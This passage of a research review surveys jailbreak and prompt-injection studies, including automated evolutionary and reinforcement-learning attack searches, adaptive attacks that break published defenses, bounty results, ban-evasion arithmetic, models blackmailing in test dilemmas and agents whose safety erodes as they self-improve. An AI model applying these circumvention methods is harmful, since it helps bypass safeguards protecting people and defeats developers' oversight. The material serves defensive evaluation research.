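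Real judges tend to make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found that when three of their judges were all wrong about a reply, the fourth was much less accurate than usual. This weakens a reassuring result from Chouldechova and colleagues, who repeated an experiment in which one model picks the most harmful-looking of many replies and another decides whether it counts as a success. The success rate was only modestly lower than when a single model did both jobs. But the original researchers had trained the two models in the same way on similar data, so they probably shared many errors. Having people read a random sample of the reported successes is a better check, though it costs more.

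### Replies that neither refuse nor help

A model may agree to a harmful request and then give an answer that is vague, wrong or incoherent. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published result in which translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. Most of the replies they got were empty or made no sense. They built a judge that scores a reply as

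(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. If a cheerful reply is rated 0.1 on both, its score is 0.1, whereas a check against a list of refusal phrases would count it as a full success.

Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that checks for a list of refusal phrases scored replies 0.48 too high on average, while their own judge and the HarmBench classifier were off by about 0.01. The phrase list also tended to rank the jailbreak methods in the wrong order. In GPTFuzzer's test, by contrast, a similar list missed two-thirds of the real jailbreaks, possibly because it counted warnings within harmful replies as refusals.

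Like a refusal list, AutoDAN's fitness score doesn't measure whether an answer is useful, because it rewards a promise to comply regardless of what follows.

A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on a model trained not to refuse, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions that it would have answered anyway. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers.

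In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss on questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, then jailbroke the models and checked whether their answers were right. The jailbreak tax is the fraction of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. If a model normally gets 90% of questions right but only 45% of those it answers when jailbroken, the tax is 50%.

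The eight attacks tested included AutoDAN. The tax on accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and attacks that prevented refusals equally often could have very different taxes. The highest came from PAIR, which may rewrite the question along with the text around it. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused mathematics problems about bombs and drugs without any extra training. PAIR and a related attack got it to answer more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

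Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that larger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken, but a later study of stronger models did. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33% of its accuracy on average, while the more capable Opus 4.6 lost 8% when it was allowed to reason at length. Many of these jailbreaks hide the request in a code, which weaker models often fail to decode. This may explain why the two studies got different results.

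Selecting for evasion doesn't necessarily make the answers less useful. Zhu and colleagues tested text that an automated search had optimized to get past Anthropic's filters, and found that it reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. In a test on another Claude model, the texts that evaded the filter better did no more damage than the others. The loss may be larger on long tasks, where an early mistake can spoil later steps. In a preliminary test on one such task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average.

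## Searches against defended, retrained and recent models

The first searches attacked safeguards that didn't change during the search. In practice, developers respond to attacks by retraining the model, adding defenses around it or replacing it with a stronger one. Tests of these changes can give very different results depending on whether the attacks evolved before or after the change.

### Retraining on evolved prompts

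Samvelyan and colleagues tried the simplest response, training a model on the prompts that had jailbroken it. They ran Rainbow Teaming 15 times against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and collected 1,500 prompts. They set aside 300 prompts, from three of the runs, for testing. A larger Llama 2 model wrote safe refusals to the other 1,200, and the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on those prompts and refusals.

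After the fine-tuning, the success rate of the 300 held-out prompts, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 92% to 0.3%, or about one prompt. PAIR's success rate on the JailbreakBench behaviors fell from 14% to zero. The model lost less than one percentage point on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and its helpfulness score barely changed.

Samvelyan and colleagues then reran the search from the beginning against the retrained model. After 2,000 iterations, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded.

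To see how both results can be true, let *s*(*A*, *B*) be the success rate on model *B* of prompts that evolved on model *A*. With *O* for the original model and *R* for the retrained one, the three measurements are

*s*(*O*, *O*) = 92%, *s*(*O*, *R*) = 0.3%, *s*(*R*, *R*) = 39%

The retrained model wasn't trained on the held-out prompts, but they came from searches against the original model, so selection had fitted them to the original model's weaknesses. Suppose that model had two weaknesses, one that a search finds quickly and one that takes longer. Nearly all the prompts would exploit the first. If retraining removed only that one, nearly all the held-out prompts would fail, but a new search could still find the second. Or the retrained model may have learned to recognize the typical wording of Rainbow Teaming prompts, and the new search found requests worded differently. The experiment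 doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The 39% success rate measures resistance to selection, because those prompts evolved against the safeguard under test, while the 0.3% rate measures resistance to an attacker who reuses old prompts. Retraining helped in both cases, and the share of archive cells without a successful prompt rose from 8% to 61%. But a developer who tested only with old prompts would underestimate an adaptive attacker's success rate by a factor of 130.

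The 39% success rate applies only to a search of that length over the same risk categories and attack styles. Samvelyan and colleagues expect more rounds of attack and retraining to make the model more robust, but they ran only one, so it is unclear whether the rate would keep falling toward zero or level off first.

### Published defenses under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap when they attacked 12 published defenses, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. For each defense, they chose the search method they thought most likely to work. They used a genetic algorithm on eight and reinforcement learning on the other four, and they also tested one defense with a gradient-based attack. The genetic algorithm uses a language model to make the mutations and grew out of early results with AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs.

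Most of the genetic algorithm tests involved prompt injection. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out tasks such as managing email while reading text that an attacker may have altered. The table leaves out four text filters.

| Defense | How it works | Search | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Genetic | Over 95 |
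| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Genetic | Over 95 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | Genetic | 96 |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Genetic | 76 to 95 |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt optimized against known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 98 |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
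| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injection | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| Data Sentinel | Gives the model a hidden test task | Reinforcement learning | Over 80 |

The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted, so it isn't strictly an attack success rate. The genetic algorithm also got past all four text filters most of the time.

In static tests, attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt-based defenses at the top of the table, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The genetic algorithm defeated all three almost every time. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked on models with prompt-based defenses and the kinds that worked on the same models without them. The defensive prompts had apparently blocked particular known attacks but left the models' underlying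 weaknesses in place.

An attacker can sometimes succeed without knowing how a defense works. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about the defense, and 95% of the time when the model that wrote the mutations had information about the defense's design.

These results show little about how fast selection works. The search had many tries, feedback and a capable rewriting model, and it was not compared with an equal number of independent tries. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether each defense could fail, not how much computing an attack would need. A defense could count as broken even if it made attacks take a thousand times as much computing. The genetic algorithm also missed some weaknesses, since human contestants did better on a selected set of scenarios.

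Static tests still give reassuring results for recent models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tested a range of systems with known attacks, which raised the average share of unsafe replies only from 11% on plain requests to 19%. Three systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies to the attacks than to the plain requests. Familiar attacks may make those models more likely to refuse.

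### Evolving the attack procedure

Most evolutionary searches change the text of a prompt but not the procedure that produces it. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evolved the procedures themselves, starting with 47 published attacks written as programs. An AI agent rewrote the programs, and the system kept a new version only if its success rate on 50 harmful requests, averaged over four target models, was higher than its parent's.

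This kind of revision improved 44 of the 47 attacks and raised their mean success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. Combining two attacks raised the success rate further, by an average of 10.7 percentage points over the better parent. Ten attacks that the agent devised without assigned parents had an average success rate of 83%.

All of these rates come from the same requests and models used to select the surviving versions, so they are partly due to luck and specialization. Ma and colleagues therefore froze the collection and tested its best members on 50 new requests and seven models, three of which had not been used in the evolution. Eleven evolved attacks succeeded 76% of the time on average, compared with 39% for the five best originals. On the three new models, the averages were 65% and 37%.

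The gain on the new models was very uneven. The paper's results for individual attacks give these averages:

| New target model | Best original attacks (%) | Best evolved attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 27 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46 | 45 |
| MiniMax M3 | 40 | 87 |

Evolving attacks against other models therefore did not improve their average success on Gemini. One attack's success rate fell from 96.5% on the models it evolved against to 12% on Gemini, while another's rose from 78% to 84%. Rainbow Teaming's prompts showed the same local adaptation, which here appears in whole attack procedures.

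An attacker with a varied collection of attacks can switch to another when one fails. In a further test, Ma and colleagues gave an AI agent the full collection and let it adapt the attacks, with at most ten queries to the target per request. The agent succeeded on 100% of requests against GPT-5.6-Sol, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. It needed no more than four queries per request against GPT-5.6-Sol, which may be partly because a sibling model, GPT-5.6-Luna, was one of the four used during evolution.

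The ten queries don't include those used to evolve the collection, so the figures cover only the queries needed for each new request after that. They also depend on a single judge model, though Ma and colleagues report that it agreed closely with people on a sample of replies.

A smaller test helps separate the effect of evolution from the effects of human knowledge and the agent's own ability. Given ten queries for each of 20 requests to Gemini, the agent succeeded on five requests without the attack collection, ten with the published human-made attacks, and 15 with both the published and evolved attacks. Each set of attacks added five successes, but with only 20 requests, chance could account for much of either difference. A second agent went from six successes without the collection to ten with all of it.

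The choice between static and adaptive testing also matters for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. Known attacks raised its rate of unsafe replies by only 3.3 percentage points in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. Each of the 11 evolved attacks that Ma and colleagues tested on it succeeded on 74% to 100% of requests, while the five original attacks succeeded on 10% to 44%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different requests and judges, and GPT-OSS was among the models the attacks evolved against. But an attacker targeting this model would also evolve attacks against it.

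### Stronger and newer models

Ma and colleagues did not test OpenAI's GPT-6 series, Anthropic's Claude Fable series or Google's Gemini 4. Evidence suggests that the GPT-6 and Claude Fable models are harder to jailbreak, but it comes from different kinds of test.

GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company reports. The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of nearly five. OpenAI also retested Astra on jailbreaks it had found earlier and ran new rounds of automated attacks with its latest attacking models. The new rounds are the more relevant check on resistance to selection, and OpenAI says they confirmed the improvement. The 91.5% refusal rate alone doesn't show how often Astra would fail against a long search aimed at it.

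Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. But the underlying model, Claude Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of such requests on Anthropic's website. A deployed system may therefore be well protected even if the model's trained refusals have weakened slightly, as long as its other safeguards stay in place.

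In an outside study, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models*, Franco ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and had three judge models check every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's replies.

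An attack developed on a weak model can work on much stronger models with newer safeguards. *CoFiBreak* (2026) used reward-based training, not evolution, to train an attacking model against only the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, then replayed its multi-turn attacks unchanged on other models. Against Claude Opus 4.6, they succeeded on 13% of requests with one try and 53% with ten. If the tries were independent and the requests equally hard, ten tries would have succeeded on about 76%, so difficulty again varied a lot between requests. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attacks succeeded on 90% of requests with ten tries.

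### Training attacker and defender against each other

Nasr and colleagues compare current language-model defenses with earlier work on image classifiers. Training classifiers on a fixed set of attacks failed as soon as attackers adapted. The classifiers became meaningfully robust only when researchers generated new attacks throughout training, and only against the kinds of attack included in that training.

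In *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary search to attack models that read both images and text. The search left the images alone and evolved the text, combining features of successful prompts with weaker ones. Against a fixed model, five generations of 60 candidates raised the success rate from 39% to 79% when GPT-5 did the rewriting. Mutation alone soon stopped producing improvements, and the search did much better when it could transfer features between families of attack.

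Each round of the full procedure attacks the current model, adds every successful prompt to an archive, and fine-tunes the model on the archive and a much larger number of harmless conversations. The next round targets the retrained model. Shi and colleagues ran three rounds of 20 candidates each and compared the result with a model they had fine-tuned once on the original, unevolved attacks.

Attacks of kinds not in the training data succeeded against a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters 21% of the time before any retraining, 7.7% after the single fine-tuning and 2.5% after the three rounds of retraining. After the three rounds, the model refused none of the harmless test requests. Adding a defensive system prompt to the original model also cut the success rate to 2.5%, but that model then refused 20% of harmless requests.

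The experiment is weaker evidence about an arms race than its design suggests. Shi and colleagues scored the final models on fixed sets of attacks, so their 2.5% is comparable to Rainbow Teaming's 0.3% after retraining, not to its 39%. Some of the percentages also imply test sets of only about a dozen prompts. The comparison model was trained on unevolved attacks, so the benefit could come from better training examples rather than from repeated rounds. A third model, retrained after a single round of evolution, would have been a useful comparison.

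OpenAI has used the same idea on a far larger scale. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used attacks produced by reinforcement learning to find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a stronger attacking model with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for some of its largest post-training runs.

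GPT-Red learns by self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models train at the same time. In each round, the attacker may alter one piece of untrusted text, such as an email or a web page, that the defender will read during a task. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. The attacker is rewarded if the defender follows the injected instructions, and the defender is rewarded if it resists them and finishes its original task. Both then update their weights, so the attacker carries its skill into the next round rather than the text of a successful prompt.

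The attacker's success rate fell when the defender learned to resist a method and recovered when the attacker found another. In a smaller experiment, later versions of the attacker did better against nearly all versions of the defender, early and late, so the attacker was improving in general, not just cycling through the same few methods.

An attacker trained against a fixed defender got better at beating that defender and worse against others. Training against a single defender often produced a narrow set of attacks, even when the defender was also learning, while training against many kept the attacks varied. These results resemble local adaptation in evolved prompts, although the method is different.

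Wallace and colleagues also provide some of the comparisons at equal numbers of queries that the founding evolutionary papers lack. They had an attacking model with fixed weights use the same number of queries either to make independent attempts or to revise its attack after seeing each result. Revision succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. PAIR and TAP had done worse than independent attempts in *Red-TTT*, so the value of feedback seems to depend on how well the attacking model uses it.

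### How far the hardening goes

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which a user's message tries to override higher-priority instructions. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for these attacks, it fails a sixth as often as the best production model from four months earlier. One type of attack that GPT-Red's predecessor found succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but succeeds less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals.

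Wallace and colleagues made some of the tests harder than the training. They trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the more successful half. They also kept whole datasets and the entire field of agentic coding out of training. In these tests the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, a large improvement but far below the 99.95% that the 0.05% figure implies.

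In another test, GPT-Red developed new attacks against each model and could see the model's replies. It had found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded. Comparing these figures directly overstates the improvement, because the first is a share of scenarios and the second is a share of attempts. If each attempt independently had a 4% chance of success, an attacker would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. However, the test left out the additional protections around the model in a real product.

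This is a better test of resistance to selection than a fixed list of attacks, because GPT-Red could revise its text in response to GPT-5.6's behavior. But GPT-Red's weights had adapted to models up to GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the defender was trained last. Training a new attacker against GPT-5.6 would be the full equivalent of rerunning Rainbow Teaming on the retrained Llama 2. OpenAI reports that, as it scaled up self-play, it kept finding new threats that could break existing models, and that further training then reduced them.

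GPT-5.6 Sol's results also show how specific this hardening can be. The model failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but RedDarwin's agent jailbroke it on every request within four queries. OpenAI's tests concern injected instructions that conflict with a higher-priority one, while RedDarwin's attacks persuade the model to answer a harmful question. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks of the second kind. As with image classifiers, the defense apparently improved mainly against the attacks used in its training.

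A developer that keeps generating attacks and retraining can therefore stay ahead of a particular kind of attacker, at least over the months these results cover. The developer must also choose the right kinds of attack to generate, because an outside attacker needs to find only one kind that the training neglected.

### Safety training that carries over

Developers could avoid part of this race if training on some situations also protected a model in others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies when this happens. It tests Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could reach a goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being replaced.

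Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered its average rate of misbehavior across three kinds of dilemma only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The AI acted well in both sets of examples, so most of the improvement came from the reasoning.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried examples that were quite unlike the test. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of the closely matched examples did. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader audit of its behavior. The results depended heavily on the quality of the answers, and the misbehavior rate was 19% when Claude didn't first rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's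 statement of its values.

Training that closely matched the test could also hide remaining problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial dilemmas of this kind, almost never chose blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the broader methods. Its low blackmail rate and the retrained Llama 2's 0.3% were both misleading because the tests resembled the training.

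Another approach taught the values through documents instead of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about Anthropic's statement of values and on stories about AIs behaving well, few of which resembled the test. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The study doesn't show whether those benefits would survive training that rewards something else. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

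These results make it plausible that training on reasons would protect a model against jailbreaks it has never seen. But the dilemmas were a fixed test of the model's own conduct, and no one searched for wordings that would make it fail. Kutasov and colleagues themselves think it is sensible to train directly against a narrow weakness, such as one specific jailbreak. To find out whether training on reasons resists selection, researchers could train two copies of a model, one on refusals alone and one on refusals with reasons, and run a new search of equal length against each.

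## How long people take to break deployed safeguards

Chatbot users were evolving jailbreaks before researchers automated the process. They posted prompts that worked, copied each other's, and edited them when a model update made them fail. Copies inherited wording, edits introduced variation, and users selected prompts by choosing which to repost. Records of this activity, along with contests and paid tests, give some idea of how much effort it takes to break a deployed safeguard.

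### Jailbreaks shared online

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, mostly on Reddit, the chat platform Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, which came from 803 accounts. While 79% of those accounts shared a jailbreak only once, 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days. One account refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, moving on to newer models as companies released them.

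To trace families of prompts, Shen and colleagues linked texts that were similar enough and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into 131 clusters. They call these clusters "communities", meaning groups of related texts rather than people. About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters involved two accounts and lasted 42 days from first post to last, while the 11 largest involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days.

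These lifespans measure how long people kept posting variants, not how long the variants worked. Some are also underestimates, because new prompts were still appearing in three of the largest clusters when the study ended in December 2023.

The jailbreaks grew longer over the year, and their length peaked in the three months when OpenAI released updated models. Prompts in the cluster that began with the original "Do Anything Now" text averaged 426 tokens, while those in a more elaborate cluster averaged 934. The first cluster stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI had patched the weakness. But the correlation between length and success was weak enough to be chance. Prompts may have grown because people find it easier to add text than to cut it, as *ESPO* found with language models.

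If people mainly copied what worked, prompts from the large clusters should have succeeded more often than the rest. Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the large clusters and 129 from the small ones on GPT-3.5, using 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbade. The average success rates were close, at 69% and 64%. But 27% of the large-cluster prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with 12% of the small-cluster prompts. So selection seems to have favored effective prompts, but not strongly. Most users had no way to test a prompt on hundreds of questions, and some wanted entertainment more than forbidden information.

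Shen and colleagues then ran the same prompts on later versions of GPT-3.5. The table gives the percentage of tries that drew an answer.

| Version | No jailbreak | Large clusters, average | Large clusters, best prompt | Small clusters, average | Small clusters, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41 | 69 | 100 | 64 | 100 |
| June 2023 | 41 | 67 | 100 | 61 | 100 |
| November 2023 | 42 | 10 | 48 | 16 | 87 |

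The November version answered questions without a jailbreak as often as before, so OpenAI had apparently made it better at recognizing jailbreaks rather than harm. It refused even to add 1 and 1 when some of the old jailbreaks came before the question.

Prompts from the large clusters were slightly more effective before the update but less effective after it. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, where a type does worse because it is common and its enemies have adapted to it. A developer is more likely to see a popular jailbreak and train against it, so some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts. One cluster took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Public records therefore probably miss some of the prompts that last longest.

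The November safeguard was also easy to wear down. When Shen and colleagues altered the old prompts automatically, the best prompt's success rate rose from 48% to as much as 86%. Fewer than ten altered copies were typically enough to beat a prompt's original rate. But the average across all prompts recovered to only 27–39%, so most prompts remained less effective than before the update.

### People compared with automated search

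Nasr and colleagues, whose genetic search broke most of the published defenses they tried it on, also held an online attack contest with more than 500 participants. On a shared subset of scenarios and defenses, a fixed list of known attacks never succeeded, the search succeeded 69% of the time, and the participants collectively succeeded every time. The participants had only limited information and feedback from the systems they attacked.

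The contest result is collective, so it doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the search, or even close to it. If each of 500 people had a 1% chance of breaking a given case, at least one of them would break it 99% of the time. A fairer comparison would give the search as many runs from different starting points as there were people.

However, whether the successful attacker was typical doesn't matter to a developer who wants to know the worst case. The search failed on 31% of the cases in which somebody found a working attack, so a developer relying on it alone would have judged all of those cases safe. An automated search's success rate is a lower bound on what attackers can do, and the search alone doesn't show how much more they can do.

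The search may still be a reasonable guide to which defenses are stronger. Participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON, which also resisted the search best of the three. These counts are only rough support because they depend on how many people tried to break each defense.

People may not keep their lead over automated methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by four private firms that combine human experts with automated methods. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required unlocking forbidden behavior without making the model much less capable. But OpenAI's own automated testing found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and the company then added protections against them.

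But OpenAI had large advantages over an outside attacker in its testing. It could use the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. One part of the testing used as much compute as a single A100 chip running for 23 years, not counting the attacking models. It is also unclear whether the jailbreaks OpenAI found would have met the criteria applied to the outside firms.

### Bounties on Anthropic's filters

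The filters available in 2023 did little against shared jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues tested three, which lowered the average success rate by nine, three and two percentage points. The best evidence that filters can do much better comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a prototype safeguard that blocks specific scientific knowledge related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Anthropic used it to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet and invited outsiders to get answers to ten forbidden questions by any method. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, or about 16 hours each.

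Participants could win $15,000, but none succeeded, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*. Anthropic's later *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bounty program found one universal jailbreak, possibly in a later round. The protection raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of harmless questions.

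The successor system uses less compute and seems to be stronger. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on it, and none found a universal jailbreak that consistently drew highly detailed answers to all the target questions. They also found weaknesses in it more slowly than in the other systems tested. It uses less compute partly because it relies on probes that read the model's internal activity, so it is no longer purely a prompt-level safeguard.

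Finding no universal jailbreaks in the new system is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. Suppose attackers found them in the original system at an average rate of one per 3,000 hours. If the new system were equally weak, 1,700 hours of work would still turn up none 57% of the time. Even if the true rate were one per 1,000 hours, the chance of finding none would be 18%. Attackers also found smaller weaknesses more slowly in the new system, which is better evidence of improvement because there were more of them to count.

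Anthropic also defined success strictly. In the first bounty, someone who got detailed answers to nine of the ten questions had failed, though a real attacker might have needed only one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a reason to focus on universal jailbreaks anyway. Serious misuse in cybersecurity takes dozens or hundreds of turns of conversation, so an attacker who needed a separate jailbreak for each turn would make slow progress. That argument is weaker when one good answer would give the attacker what they need.

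### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

Official testers measure how long an expert needs to break a system's safeguards, which is more informative than counting successes when every system eventually fails. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden questions roughly as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

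The UK's AI Security Institute compared the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes and the later system's in just over 7 hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a 40-fold improvement between model generations.

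Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and the topic matters almost as much as the system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) puts the time to break a single model's safeguards at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, a 30-fold difference. Some other recent systems still failed against simple, publicly available jailbreaks.

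Safeguards also did not improve automatically as models became more capable. In data from a public attack contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of the variation to how much work companies put into their defenses. These records are evidence that developers can slow attackers down, but not that they generally do.

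The 10 minutes and the 7 hours also cover different work. The expert broke the earlier system with a publicly known weakness, so the 10 minutes don't include the time somebody else had spent finding it. The later system required a new jailbreak, and the 7 hours include the time spent developing it.

A jailbreak that takes hours to find can take only minutes per attacker on average if people share it. If one person spends 7 hours finding a jailbreak and 99 others each spend 10 minutes applying it, the total is 23.5 hours, or about 14 minutes per attacker. A developer can prevent this by fixing the weakness before the jailbreak spreads, and how quickly it does so may matter as much as the initial 7 hours. In Shen and colleagues' data, jailbreaks reached websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord, which would leave time for a fix if the developer noticed the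 first post. No fix is possible with open-weight models, because attackers have their own copies.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as automation improves. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attack that once took a skilled person a day might take mostly computing time, though the institute's figures for the two systems can't be used to convert between expert hours and computing time.

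### Who attacks, and what each try costs

All of these records depend on who chose to take part, and unreported jailbreaks make safeguards look stronger than they are. Bounty hunters want the reward or the challenge. A person who wanted to build a weapon would have little reason to report a working jailbreak for $15,000, and someone who sells access to jailbroken models would have a reason not to report one.

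Other features of the tests make safeguards look weaker. The institute's testers are specialists, and the institute expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack. The firms that tested GPT-6 Astra could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, but ordinary users can't. Real attackers also risk losing their accounts. OpenAI says it may move suspicious accounts to stricter settings, restrict their access to some capabilities, or ban them.

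Bans change the arithmetic of repeated tries. Let *p* be the chance that a try succeeds and *b* the chance that a failed try leads to a ban. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If *p* is 1% and *b* is 5%, this comes to 17%, so the attacker would need about six accounts on average. If an evolved prompt raises *p* to 10%, the chance per account rises to 69%. Without bans, the attacker would eventually succeed with either prompt, and the better one would only save time. When each failure may lead to a ban, the better prompt can determine whether the attack succeeds at all. Bans therefore hinder blind retrying more than they hinder selection.

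OpenAI argues that an attacker's effort rises exponentially with the length of a task if every turn needs its own jailbreak. This is true if a single failure ends the attempt. With a 90% chance of success on each turn, an attacker would then get through 50 turns only about 0.5% of the time. But an attacker who can retry each failed turn needs only about 56 tries on average, so the effort rises in proportion to the number of turns. How close a real system comes to the exponential case depends on how quickly it detects failed tries and acts on them.

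An attacker whose account is banned can open a new one and resume from the best prompt found so far, whereas a patch to the model may make that prompt useless. The attacker can also run the early generations of the search, when prompts often fail, on an open-weight model, where nobody can impose a ban, and use a commercial account only for the final tries. This shortcut is limited because prompts evolved on the weaker open-weight model adapt to it and may work less well on the commercial one.

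## Experiments on agents that evolve without an attacker

Bans, patches and bounties are meant for cases where somebody is trying to break the safeguard. But a developer who evolves an agent usually wants something ordinary, such as better code or more completed web tasks, and the score used to select versions may not measure safety at all. Since 2025 several teams have measured agents' safety before and after letting them improve at ordinary work, and in most of these experiments safety got worse.

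Depending on the experiment, each version of an agent passes on a workflow, a program, a prompt, a store of notes or a set of weights to the next. Some experiments keep the best of many variants, as a jailbreak search does. Others follow a single agent as it changes, so selection among agents can't explain the decline.

### Workflows chosen for their coding scores

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, used AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows. A workflow is code that determines how often an agent calls its language model, what instructions it sends, and what it does with the replies. AFlow started with a workflow that asked the model for an answer once. Over 20 iterations, it altered earlier workflows and scored the results on ordinary programming problems. It chose which workflows to build on using a tree search broadly like GPTFuzzer's. The language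 model, Qwen2.5-72B, stayed the same throughout.

The researchers then gave the original workflow and the best evolved one the same 160 requests for malicious code. Refusals fell from 58 (36.3%) to 9 (5.6%), and the share of requests that resulted in harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

Nothing in the evolved workflow looks dangerous. The model generates three separate answers, and a further step selects one. On programming problems this presumably helps because a more complete answer is more likely to pass the tests. On a harmful request, the same preference for completeness favors the more harmful answer. In one case, one candidate program only printed a message pretending to contact an attacker's server, while another really contacted it. The selection step chose the program that made contact because it was more detailed.

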